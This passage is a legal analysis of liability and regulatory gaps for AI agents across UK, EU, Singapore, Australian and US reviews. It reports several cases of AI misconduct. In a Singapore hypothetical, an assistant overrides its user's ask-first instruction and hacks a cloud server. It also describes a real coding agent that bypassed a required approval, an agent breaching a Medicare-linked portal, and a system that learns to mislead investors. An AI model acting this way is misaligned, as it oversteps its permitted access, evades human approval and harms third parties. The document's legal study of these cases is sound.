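The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements bring in more money and starts making them. Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Knowledge would be hard to prove because no employee reads the messages before they go out. Recklessness requires the company to have been aware of the risk and to have taken it unreasonably, which is also hard to prove if the company had tested the system well and didn't expect it to make false statements. If prosecutors can prove neither, nobody can be convicted of this offence, even though the system has misled investors into signing agreements.

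The Taskforce takes a similar view of deceit, the civil wrong of deliberately or recklessly misleading someone. The developer or user must have intended the false output, or been reckless about its truth, and must have intended someone to believe it. A&O Shearman notes that nobody needs to have reviewed the particular message, as long as people were sufficiently involved in setting the system's objectives or deploying it.

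### Why the two reviews differ

The two bodies don't seem to disagree much about what the law is. Michael Workman, the lead lawyer on the Law Commission's paper, was also in the Taskforce's expert group. They differ mainly in their aims. The Law Commission wants to identify the areas most in need of reform, so it has reason to report every doubtful element and can raise radical options such as legal personality for AI. The Taskforce exists partly to promote the use of English law for new technology, and aimed to reduce uncertainty. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team deliberately gave no opinion on what the law should be.

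The Taskforce therefore asked whether courts could resolve these cases with existing principles. Courts nearly always can, if only by leaving the loss with the victim. So the Taskforce can be confident in English law even if many victims go uncompensated, and its statement does not prove that there are no liability gaps.

The reviews also differ in scope. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists competition claims, data protection and the use of AI by public authorities among the areas the Taskforce excluded. The Law Commission, by contrast, worries about two competitors' agents fixing prices without their owners' knowledge. It also discusses government decisions, where opacity is a particular problem because officials must consider the relevant facts and ignore irrelevant ones. If an opaque system refuses someone a spousal visa, it may be impossible to tell whether the refusal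 depended on the applicant's relationship or hair colour.

Consultation did not change the Taskforce's main conclusion. According to Mishcon de Reya, the final statement adds non-delegable duties, material contribution and contributory negligence to the January 2026 draft, and substantially revises the analysis of defamation. The first two additions help victims, but contributory negligence helps defendants because a court can reduce the damages awarded to a user who, for example, ignored the instructions.

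The consultation also attracted questions about liability gaps. Lavy described two gaps, one where a reasonable decision to use AI causes harm and another where causation is difficult to prove. He considers the causation gap more theoretical than real, because courts found a way to deal with causation in the mesothelioma cases. He also stresses that, in practice, someone has decided to use the AI system. That identifies a possible defendant, but it doesn't help the victim if the decision was reasonable.

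### How legislatures have responded

Some legislatures have already changed the elements found to be weak in these reviews. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the company proves otherwise.

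These rules would help the family in the household robot example, but not many other victims of AI agents. Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or the loss of data that people don't use professionally. A business whose server an agent breaks into cannot claim, nor can a consumer who has only lost money. In England and Wales, the Law Commission is reviewing whether product liability should cover pure software.

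The EU also considered an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive Executive Summary* explains that the proposal covered damage from the output of any AI system, whatever its level of risk. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault led to the harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses and others outside the product liability rules therefore still depend on national law to prove fault and causation.

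California's AB 316 deals with a narrower problem. It bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously, but expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A deployer can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. If the Taskforce is right, English courts would usually reject the autonomy defence even without such a law.

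The UK has gone further for self-driving cars, after a separate Law Commission project. According to Interface, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 the person in charge of a car is not criminally liable for how it drives itself, and responsibility passes to the manufacturer or software developer. This works partly because driving is one activity with detailed rules. A similar law would be harder to write for an agent that might both book hotels and write software.

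### What falls outside the elements

Reviewing each element separately can make a claim look stronger than it is. Suppose a claimant has a 70% chance of proving each of duty, breach, causation and foreseeability, and the four chances are independent. The claimant then has only about a 24% chance of proving all four.

The cost of proof is not an element of any claim, so it is easy to overlook. The Law Commission mentions expensive experts and trade secrets as practical problems but doesn't try to measure them. It cites *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin case in which an offender challenged a sentence based partly on the risk-scoring tool COMPAS. The tool's method was a trade secret, and the offender lost. One judge noted that the developers had given few answers to repeated questions about how it worked. An English court's willingness to draw inferences from missing records is little help to a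 shopkeeper who can't afford to sue. The Law Commission also notes that the companies in an AI supply chain may be in many countries, which can make a judgment hard to enforce.

Gaps in prevention are even easier to miss. A reviewer could conclude that every element of negligence works for the hospital agent that cancels orders and still not know whether any official could have delayed the agent's release.

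## Working a hypothetical case through the law

Reviewers who take a claim apart usually invent a new example for each element, so they may never learn whether one victim could get through all of them. The scenario method keeps to a single story:

1. The auditor writes a realistic story, with enough detail for a court to decide it.
2. The auditor names everyone involved and notes what each of them controlled.
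3. For each victim, the auditor tries every legal route against every possible defendant.
4. The auditor records who recovers what from whom, and where each failed claim broke down.

Two recent projects used this method and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. A group of more than 20 lawyers in Singapore mostly thought the common law (judge-made law, including most of contract and tort) could deal with many harms from AI agents. In Britain, a research institute and a law firm found hardly any effective protection against AI assistants.

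### Alice's assistant hacks a server

The Singapore lawyers met between March and May 2026 at the invitation of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. They came from universities, law firms, government, and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Their views were not their employers' official positions. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) describes the case they worked through.

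Alice uses Company Y's personal assistant, an agent that operates a web browser by clicking and typing as a person would. Y's terms allow everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings and forbid illegal ones. They also warn that the agent may do unexpected things and that the user is responsible if it does. Alice gives the agent a link to a document that contains her phone number and card details and is stored by a cloud company, Z. Whenever she sets a new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact, such as buying something or opening private data she has not authorised it to access.

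One day she tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. It hacks into Z's servers to get the data, although Z has industry-standard security. The break-in prolongs the outage and costs Z money. It also accidentally makes other people's documents public, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent had classed the hack as a high-impact action that required Alice's permission, but it went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

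The story resembles the Australian fitness-class case, but Alice's instruction to ask first makes it harder to blame the user. A real incident the group heard about makes the story more plausible. A coding agent needed the head of engineering's approval to release a bug fix, but he was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix.

### Contracts don't help strangers

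The group considered contracts an efficient way to divide risk in advance. For example, a company whose agent buys supplies could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week, then have an employee check the purchases weekly. But Z and the people whose data leaked have no such contract with Y or the model developer.

Contract law may even leave Alice liable. If Z sued her, she would want Y to pay, and Y would cite the term that makes users responsible for whatever the agent does. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act limits some disclaimers, and the group left open how far companies should be able to disclaim liability. If Alice is also a customer of Z, Z's terms might make her liable for damage done by software she connected to her account. The group did not examine this possibility.

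### Was anyone negligent?

The lawyers generally agreed that carelessness by any of the actors could foreseeably harm Z and the others. But Singapore law also requires proximity, a sufficiently close and direct relationship between claimant and defendant. Nothing in the story connects Y with Z until the agent breaks in, and if Y owed Z a duty of care, it might owe one to the whole world. The main argument for a duty is that companies intend agents for mass use and are expected to keep patching them, so they ought to have in mind the people those agents can reach. Some members thought control over the agent could also create proximity. Either argument would need a limit, and the group did not settle on one.

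Assuming there was a duty, the next step is to ask what each actor could have done with what it controlled. The table summarises the group's suggestions and compares them with the facts in the story.

| Actor | What reasonable care might have required | What the story says |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions, block illegal or harmful acts, and tell other firms about remaining weaknesses | Nothing about its training or tests |
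| Tooling provider, whose software carries out the agent's clicks | Supply a working tool, and perhaps block websites known to be harmful | The tool worked correctly |
| Company Y, the system provider | Test whether the agent obeys instructions and avoids illegal acts, and let users approve actions | It gave a general warning, but its tests are not described |
| Alice, the user | Tell the agent when to ask, and monitor it | She gave the instruction every time, but was asleep |
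| Z | Maintain ordinary security, and perhaps add barriers against agents, such as CAPTCHA tests | It had industry-standard security |

Alice seems to have been careful enough. The group proposed judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and few such users would watch an agent all night. An agent that needed constant watching would also save her little work.

Y's warning is harder to assess. Warning people can be part of taking care, but Alice can learn almost nothing from "unexpected actions" about what to guard against. Y would struggle to write a more specific list for an agent that can do nearly anything in a browser. Z never saw the warning or agreed to it.

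Z's best chance is probably against Y or the model developer, but the story doesn't include the facts that would decide those claims. Suppose Y had tested the agent 100 times with the user unreachable, and in five of those tests it had ignored the instruction to ask. Z would have a strong case on breach if Y then released the agent without a fix, but a weak one if the same tests had shown no failures.

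### The agent's reasoning as evidence

Z would also have to prove whose carelessness caused the hack. The model's training, Y's design and Alice's instructions all contributed to the agent's behaviour, and the agent's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of how they combined. Taken at face value, the reasoning helps Alice because it shows that the agent took her instruction into account and then overrode it. Her lawyer could argue that a better-worded instruction would have made no difference.

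That argument has two weaknesses. The agent set aside an instruction to *ask* because nobody was awake to answer, but it might still have obeyed a flat order never to enter a system that refused it access. Its written reasoning may also be inaccurate, because a model generates it the same way as its other output and may leave out what led to the action. IMDA cites conflicting research on how much such reasoning reveals. Rerunning the task with differently worded instructions could provide better evidence.

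The lawyers disagreed about how serious these problems of proof are. Some thought courts could manage them gradually, as they have managed other complicated evidence. Others thought agents posed far worse problems than any courts have dealt with. Ordinary code can be checked for errors, at some expense, but a claimant who blames the model may have to show that its training data was inadequate, and nobody can say definitively how much data is enough.

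### Was the harm too remote?

As in English law, only the type of harm has to be foreseeable. The group discussed a company that deploys a trading agent, which then steals from other users' accounts. The company should have foreseen financial losses from bad trades, so it might be liable even if nobody expected theft. By the same reasoning, Z could recover the cost of its outage.

A defendant would reply that the hacking was unforeseeable because it is a wildly disproportionate step for an assistant that books restaurants. Some members answered that anyone who builds or uses an agent accepts the risk of unexpected behaviour, but IMDA notes that foreseeability would remain a problem without a more definite type of harm. Victims of identity theft would face a further objection, because a thief's deliberate crime came between the leak and their loss.

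The group accepted that the hack could have happened even if every actor had taken reasonable care. If they all did, Z and the identity-theft victims cannot recover damages from anyone in negligence. Their claims belong in case 6 or case 8 of the eight-case table, depending on how a court defines the type of harm.

### If victims did not have to prove fault

Existing strict liability would probably not fill that gap in Singapore. Its product liability rules are narrow and don't cover losses caused by AI. Some members compared an agent that gets out of hand to the escaping water in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), where a landowner was liable without proof of negligence after water from a reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. But courts generally apply that rule only to dangerous things, and other members hesitated to put a booking assistant in that category.

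The group therefore considered a statute that would make the model developer, system provider and deployer jointly liable. A victim could claim the full loss from any of them, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Suppose Z lost $800,000 and claimed it all from Y. If a court later found the model developer 60% responsible, Y could recover $480,000 from it. Z would be paid without having to find out which company was to blame, but Y might have to wait years to recover its money. A legislature could also name one company that always pays first, though the group expected that choice to be difficult.

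Supporters thought such a rule would compensate victims, give users more confidence and encourage companies to limit what their agents can do. Opponents made three main objections:

- **Open-ended liability.** A defective appliance can do only so much damage, whereas an agent's mistakes can spread widely and unpredictably. Firms might stay out of the market rather than accept that risk.
- **Careless users.** If companies always pay, Alice has less reason to write her instruction.
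- **No reward for care.** A company that tests thoroughly would be just as liable as one that does not.

The last objection is the weakest, because a company that tests thoroughly should cause fewer accidents and so pay less in total, even if it is liable for each one. Some members added that careful companies still choose to release a product they know to be unpredictable. The objection about open-ended liability is more serious, and the group discussed several limits, including a cap on damages, a rule that covers only high-risk uses, and a cutoff after one or two "hops" from the agent. A one-hop rule might compensate Z, whose server the agent attacked, but exclude the victims of identity theft, who are least able to absorb the loss.

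### What the Singapore lawyers concluded

A majority thought that the common law could handle many cases, though it may need some adaptation, partly because judges had already applied contract law to trades made by software in *Quoine v B2C2*. They also expected claimants to face "significant practical challenges", especially consumers, who have little bargaining power and would struggle to prove what went wrong.

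The group did not decide who should pay when everybody was careful. It listed factors that might matter, including how clearly companies disclosed the agent's limits, who profits from it and who has insurance. For claimants who have a good case but can't prove it, members suggested simpler tribunals, compulsory record-keeping and presumptions in the claimant's favour. These ideas need further study, and the group made no policy recommendations.

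### Asking whether protection works in practice

The British project grew out of a 2023 study. At the time, the government planned to leave AI to existing regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI and data on society, asked the law firm AWO to test the plan on three hypothetical scenarios. In the first, an employer uses AI to manage shifts. In the second, a lender analyses biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, as part of a mortgage application. In the third, the government department that pays benefits runs a chatbot to advise applicants.

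AWO asked five questions about each story. The questions cover what people need for effective protection, according to Alex Lawrence-Archer, a solicitor at the firm: regulation, strong regulators, rights to redress and realistic ways to enforce them. He is quoted in Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. The answers below come from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023).

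| Question | Shift management | Mortgage application | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law impose requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator probably prevent the harm by enforcing them? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the victim discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
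| Is it practical to enforce that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

The mortgage applicant's lender is subject to specific rules and a financial regulator with strong powers, and an ombudsman resolves complaints free of charge. But the applicant probably can't tell that the biometric analysis affected the decision, and so has no reason to complain. The worker has a legal claim for some of the harms, but must go to a court or an employment tribunal to enforce it. A lawyer who looked only for a right to redress would find one in all three stories and miss both problems.

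The regulators scored low partly because they lack resources. The worker and the benefits applicant depend mainly on regulators that enforce data protection and equality law across the whole economy. AWO thought it unrealistic to expect these regulators to prevent AI harms reliably, because they lack the necessary powers, money and information and have not always used the powers they have.

### Four AI assistants

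In December 2025 the institute and AWO published a larger study, *The Regulation of Delegation*. It covered "Advanced AI Assistants", which Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* quotes the report as defining by their fluent conversation, personalisation and human-like roles. Julia Smakman, a researcher at the institute, describes the four stories and the main legal obstacles in an article, Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*:

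- A *wellbeing assistant* fails to notice that a user's mental health is getting worse and doesn't direct the user to professional help. Medical device law has strict safeguards, but it applies only to products intended for a medical purpose. A company can probably avoid it by advertising "emotional support".
- A *personal assistant* manages a user's purchases and investments, but not in the user's best financial interests. Consumer law and financial regulation cover parts of this story. To prove a claim, the user would need to know why the assistant made a particular choice, and data protection law provides only general information about how a company uses personal data.
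- A *legal advice assistant* at a legal centre gives wrong advice about housing or benefits, and the user loses income. The user may have to prove that the developer fell below the required standard of care, but nobody has clearly defined that standard. It is uncertain whether failing to stop a model from inventing law counts as carelessness.
- An *AI companion* gradually reinforces a user's political views until they become more intolerant. The law offers no clear remedy for influencing someone's opinions.

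Smakman reports that in all four stories it was difficult to find any effective way for the user to get redress. According to Wiggin, the study concluded that the law of England and Wales gives "insufficient protection". MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) quotes a harsher phrase, "no meaningful protection". "Insufficient" fits the evidence better, since several laws do apply to parts of the stories.

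Others have reached similar conclusions about two of these areas. The Legal Services Board, which regulates legal services in England and Wales, found almost no standards written specifically for consumer AI legal tools, and 58% of the more general standards are unenforceable guidance (*AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*). In finance, only authorised businesses may give regulated advice, but consumers who take investment advice from AI generally don't know that, according to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*.

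### Why the findings differ

The Singapore lawyers asked who should pay for a loss, and AWO asked whether a person would really be protected from it. The choice of question can change the conclusion. Suppose the personal assistant moves $10,000 of a user's savings into a poor fund because the fund pays the assistant's provider a commission. The Singapore group could resolve this case easily, because the provider has a contract with the user and financial loss is the type of harm one would expect. But AWO would still see a failure of protection, because the user might never find out about the commission.

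The Alice case would also look worse under AWO's questions. The two about prevention would go unanswered because the Singapore group did not look at regulators' powers. Z could examine its own server logs, but a victim of identity theft might never learn which leak was responsible. Suppose a victim did find out, had lost $3,000, and had a 40% chance of winning. The claim would be worth $1,200 on average. If an expert charged $20,000 and the victims could not recover the fee, 17 of them would have to share it for the case to be worth bringing.

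The projects therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that victims would struggle to prove their claims, which is a remedy gap. The Singapore majority treated this as a practical difficulty within a legal system that mostly works, while AWO thought that rights offer little protection if people can't use them in practice.

The same difference appears in the wider British debate. Karen Croxson of the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, told a meeting in Parliament that businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do, according to DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights nevertheless found the law "patchy and confused" and warned that some victims will get no redress. It also complained that powerful developers are too free to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy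 their systems (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Croxson described companies' duties, while the committee focused mainly on what happens when companies don't meet them. Regulators also have trouble getting information. Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the UK's four main digital regulators complained that companies launching personal agents had not all approached them early or openly.

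The choice of harms explains some of the remaining difference. Alice's agent causes financial losses, which courts routinely compensate. Two of AWO's four stories involve emotional harm or changed opinions, for which the law often gives no remedy, whoever is to blame. In the companion story, comparing the AI with a human shows no gap, because a friend who slowly makes someone less tolerant is not liable either. Smakman answers that a company can now do this on a large scale, in personal conversations, and with hidden commercial interests. That is a good argument for a new rule, but it doesn't show that an existing one has stopped working.

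### How far to trust a story

Whoever writes the hypothetical case strongly influences the result. The Singapore case gives Alice and Z good safeguards and includes no wrongdoing by the companies, so it leads almost inevitably to the problem of harm without fault. If Z had left a password on a public web page, the discussion would have been about Z's carelessness. The British researchers chose situations with vulnerable users or effects on society as a whole, where weak protection matters most. Finding problems in all four of their cases shows that the gaps exist, but not how often they affect people. Auditors can reduce the writer's influence by changing one fact at a time and noting when the answer changes.

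The choice of victim also matters. In another study, AWO examined three cases in which an algorithm harms people without using their personal data. In one, a police force uses past crime records to plan patrols, and residents of heavily policed neighbourhoods are stopped and searched more often. The firm found that people harmed this way have less protection than those whose data an organisation uses, and that the law restricts who can bring a claim (Tennison, in *AWO Report*). Most of the harm in *The Regulation of Delegation* falls on the assistant's own user, who has a relationship with a company. Strangers like Z, who have no such relationship, may be worse off. Three of the paper's four assistants do harm mainly through what they tell people, so only the personal assistant that handles money is clearly an AI agent.

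Neither project could check its answers against many court decisions. *Quoine* concerned software that followed fixed rules, and the judges might reason differently about an agent that makes choices its programmer never considered. AWO's ratings are lawyers' judgments, and another firm might call a "medium" protection "low". Such ratings can also go out of date quickly. The 2023 study assumed a pending data protection bill would become law, but Parliament never passed it.

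The areas of law a project leaves out can matter even more. Alice's agent hacks a server and leaks personal data, so many lawyers would begin with computer crime and data protection. The Singapore group excluded both, along with other regulation and insurance. It also spent little time on whether the law of agency could make someone answerable for authorising the AI to act, a question that one member, Nydia Remolina, has examined separately for payments. The group's analysis of the Alice case therefore can't settle whether the people whose documents leaked have a claim under data protection law, or whether a regulator could act against one of the companies.

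## Taking inventory of statutes and regulators

The Singapore lawyers left data protection and regulators' powers out of the Alice case. An inventory begins with them. The auditor lists the laws a government already has and looks for harms that none of them covers:

1. List the harms that AI agents cause or could cause.
2. List the relevant statutes and what each regulator can do, such as demand records, order a recall or fine a company.
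3. Beside each harm, enter every statute and power that applies to it, and note whom it binds.
4. Treat a harm with no entry as a possible gap, and check court decisions before calling it a real one.

Governments like this method because each ministry can check its own laws and the result shows which statute needs amending. Australia made it the basis of its AI policy in late 2025. Within a year, the government was also planning new AI rules and a new regulator.

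### How Australia came to rely on gap analysis

Australia's industry department began consulting on safe and responsible AI in June 2023. In September 2024 it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which would have required companies to test their systems, manage risks and be open about how those systems work. Two months later a Senate committee backed a dedicated AI law for the whole economy and asked that it expressly cover general-purpose models, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024).

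Meanwhile, the government had budgeted just under A$40 million over five years for AI policy, including work to clarify and strengthen existing laws. Several agencies used this money to review their own legislation. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic and social policy, then argued that these reviews should come before any general AI law. Its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), recommends that agencies finish and publish the reviews under way and immediately start any that are missing. By the time the report appeared in December, the government's National AI Plan had moved away from the guardrails. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, ministers promise to keep assessing whether existing laws suit AI.

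The Commission wants every review to answer three questions. How do people use AI, or how will they soon? How much does that use add to the risk of harm, compared with what would happen without AI? Does existing law deal with the added risk, perhaps with better guidance or enforcement? The agency should propose changing the law only if the answer to the last question is no. The second question is useful because it keeps reviewers from blaming AI for a fraud just because the criminal used it.

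The Commission also describes four kinds of gap that a review might find:

- AI creates a new harm, or makes a rare one common. Sexual deepfakes used to be difficult to make, for example, and in 2024 Australia made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake.
- A law covers the harm but may not apply when someone uses AI to cause it.
- A law covers the harm and applies to AI, but AI makes the harm much more likely.
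- A law covers the harm, but AI makes it harder to establish who is liable.

An unclear law is an uncertainty gap, and difficulty in establishing liability can be a liability gap or a remedy gap. The Commission's list has no separate category for a prevention gap, so an agency that worked only from that list could easily miss one.

### The case for AI-specific law as a last resort

The Commission would allow AI-specific rules only where governments can't adapt existing law well enough and technology-neutral rules are infeasible or wouldn't reduce the risk enough. It has several reasons. A general ban on discrimination in hiring still works when employers change their software, and it covers employers who discriminate without AI, whom a ban on discriminatory AI would miss. A general AI law could also duplicate rules that regulators already enforce, since makers of medical devices, for example,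 already have to meet requirements similar to the guardrails. Companies may also put off investing while they wait to see how courts interpret a new law.

The Commission cites research on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to show the harm heavy regulation can do. One study found that technology venture investment in Europe fell by 24% relative to the United States, and another found that the number of new apps halved. But the GDPR is largely technology-neutral, so these studies are evidence against burdensome rules in general. They provide little evidence about whether rules written for AI are worse than others.

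Other countries offer no clear model. The Commission looked at the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and counted US states separately. Places with no AI-specific law in force produced 49% of the group's economic output, places with a broad AI law 35%, and places with a narrow one 16%.

The Commission also objects that the guardrails regulated processes, such as testing, and so did not directly prevent harm. This is its weakest objection when applied to agents, because a compulsory test is one of the few ways to find a flaw like the hospital agent's before a patient suffers. The Commission accepts this logic for cars, which must meet Australian design rules before anyone can import them, because general law would not sufficiently reduce the danger of a defective vehicle.

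Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, also argued for the guardrails. They told the Commission that AI systems and their supply chains are so opaque that existing laws are extremely difficult to apply without an overarching AI law. The Commission replied that this is true of some laws and not others, and that only a gap analysis can show which. The Human Technology Institute proposed a quick gap analysis alongside work on the guardrails. That would have caused little delay, but the Commission thought legislators could not design the guardrails properly without the results.

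### What the finished reviews found

The Commission knew of three completed reviews, by the health department, the Treasury and the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. The central bank and the banking regulator were monitoring AI but had not announced public reviews.

The Commission recommends the TGA's review as a template. The TGA judged its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI, but found that terms such as "manufacturer" and "sponsor" may need new definitions. It could tie its findings to particular provisions because it examined a single statute. However, many of its findings were that it needed to review or consult further.

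Consumer law matters more for most agents. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) concluded that the law's broad principles are generally well suited to AI. It recommended better guidance and suggested small amendments, mainly to the definitions of "goods" and "manufacturer". The table applies the laws described in the review to five harms from agents.

| Harm | Entry in Australian consumer law | Possible weakness |
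|---|---|---|
| A shop's agent gives a customer false information | Ban on misleading conduct, which needs no proof of fault | Harder to use if the agent merely left something out |
| A customer pays for an agent that doesn't do its job | Guarantees of quality or fitness for purpose | Different guarantees apply to goods and services |
| A faulty agent injures someone | Manufacturer's liability for safety defects | Covers goods, not services |
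| A dangerous agent is on sale | Compulsory recall by a minister | Covers goods, and takes a lot of staff time |
| An agent breaks into a stranger's server | Probably none | The stranger bought nothing and nobody misled them |

A company can break the ban on misleading conduct even if it acted honestly and reasonably. For false statements to customers, the ban therefore covers cases 6 and 8 of the eight-case table, where nobody was careless. The Treasury gives the example of a small business that rents a customer-service chatbot for $1,000 a month. If the chatbot misleads customers, the business is liable to them, but it may be able to recover its loss from the supplier because the chatbot was not fit for its purpose.

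Other entries depend on whether an agent is a good or a service. An Australian court has held that software customers download is a good, though some of the data bundled with it may not be. An agent that runs on the provider's computers and costs a monthly fee looks more like a service. If it is a service, an injured customer could not use the rules on safety defects, and the minister could not order a recall. The Treasury's suggested amendment to the definition of "goods" might settle this.

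The review is less reassuring about proof, where it in effect identified a possible remedy gap but did not measure it. Customers who want a refund or repair need only show that a product malfunctioned, but those who want damages must prove that the malfunction caused their loss. The Treasury admits that this may require technical information that the company has good commercial reasons to keep secret. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 31% of consumers who had complained about a problem with a purchase had not yet had it resolved. But it found too little evidence to justify presuming causation in the consumer's favour, and left a closer look at the burden of proof outside the review.

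Under Australian consumer law, a court can work out a company's state of mind from what its directors, employees and agents did, knew or intended. "Agents" here has its older legal meaning, so an AI agent's conduct may not count. The Treasury reported that nobody had given it evidence of a problem, but added that agentic AI may require further thought. It collected submissions in October and November 2024, when few consumers had used an agent, so the lack of evidence does little to show that the law is adequate. The minister was more confident, announcing in *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (Australian Treasury, 2025) that the law needed only "a handful of minor changes".

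Dividing the work among agencies also creates gaps. The Treasury did not review the parallel rules for financial products, so it could assess an agent that buys a customer the wrong fridge but not one that buys the wrong investment, even though many people will use the same agent for both.

### Can the reviews keep up?

The Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit that researches AI safety, objected to the whole approach in September 2025. It was answering the Commission's interim report, which contained much the same recommendations and also proposed pausing the guardrails. Gradient Institute's *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025) begins with a simple test. Replace "AI" in the recommendations with a new form of transport, and they still make perfect sense. The Commission had therefore assumed that advanced AI is a conventional technology, which the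 institute disputes on three grounds:

- **Pace.** A gap analysis works only if AI changes slowly enough for regulators to finish it and act on the results. Scientists don't know whether that is so, and progress could be extremely rapid.
- **Generality.** The Commission assesses risk one use at a time, but people find new uses for general-purpose systems after the review has ended.
- **Understanding.** Developers themselves understand little about how their models work internally, so regulators will struggle to judge the risks.

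The institute wanted a national body to research and measure what AI can do, so that the government would know when to act. It did not ask for broad mandatory rules straight away. In its final report, the Commission partly meets this request, as it expects the new AI Safety Institute to test emerging systems and share what it learns with regulators. But that only helps if agencies then redo their reviews, which is a slow process. The Treasury took about a year to get from discussion paper to final report, and the government took 16 months to answer the Senate committee.

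The argument about generality is especially persuasive for agents. A reviewer can list the ways a diagnostic tool might go wrong, but probably would not have predicted that a personal assistant would hack a gym. Legal experts still disagree about the conclusion. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* quotes one expert who likened the government's approach to regulating drones with road rules. Niloufer Selvadurai, of Macquarie Law School, welcomed the approach because AI has so many different and complex uses.

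### What happened in 2026

In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Three months later it changed course. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, with a bill expected in early 2027, and a new Office of AI to coordinate them. The government also promised to review whether consumer law is adequate for "agentic commerce", meaning buying and selling through agents. Nine months earlier, the Treasury's review had found the same law generally well adapted to AI.

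In June an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system, but the public did not learn of it until September. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI apologised and said it had added monitoring so that staff can stop training if a model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This suggests that the model was still in training. If so, the Commission's questions would probably have missed the danger, because they start from how people use AI and nobody was using this model yet.

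An Australian parliamentary committee, set up in August partly to examine whether existing laws are adequate, recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. A rapid review made 18 recommendations, including a duty to report misaligned AI behaviour and possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct. On 10 November the prime minister announced plans for mandatory safety protections and an AI safety regulator. Later that month, the committee's final report made more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

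The Commission could reply that its method allows AI-specific rules once someone has shown that existing law can't deal with a risk. But the breach, rather than one of the agencies' reviews, revealed this gap. The government had also announced its change of direction in July, before the breach became public, so the breach cannot be the only reason for the change.

### Inventories in the United States

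The United States tried a government-wide inventory in November 2020, when the White House budget office issued memorandum M-21-06. It told federal agencies to publish plans by May 2021 listing the statutes that gave them authority over AI. *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), by Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford University, found that 88% of the agencies it examined had not provided one. Outsiders could not tell whether an agency without a plan had no authority over AI or had not checked. An inventory therefore needs someone with the power to chase late entries, and agencies that find no relevant authority should have to write "none".

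Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez searched academic literature instead of relying on agencies. For *The Unforeseen Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Society* (2020), his dissertation at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, he searched four databases for articles about gaps that AI creates in US regulation and found 5,240 candidates. Screening reduced these to 241 articles, published between 1976 and February 2018. He classified the gaps with a scheme adapted partly from Bennett Moses's four problems and concluded that most of them did not require new regulation.

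That finding supports the view that existing law can handle agents, but the evidence is dated, since the newest article reviewed was written several years before agents appeared. A literature review also reflects what scholars have chosen to write about. It will miss harms that nobody has imagined yet, though it can include technologies that are still rare, as driverless cars were when lawyers began writing about them.

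Language models can now sort thousands of laws by the harms they cover. People usually check the results against a sample classified by hand, but a single overall accuracy figure can be misleading. Suppose a model checks 1,000 provisions against a harm that 20 of them cover, and it is right 95% of the time, both for provisions that cover the harm and for those that don't. It will find 19 of the 20 but also wrongly include 49 others. If no provision covers the harm, the model will still list about 50, so a real gap will look well covered. Anyone looking for gaps should therefore check how often the model reports coverage that isn't there, and have a lawyer read the provisions it cites.

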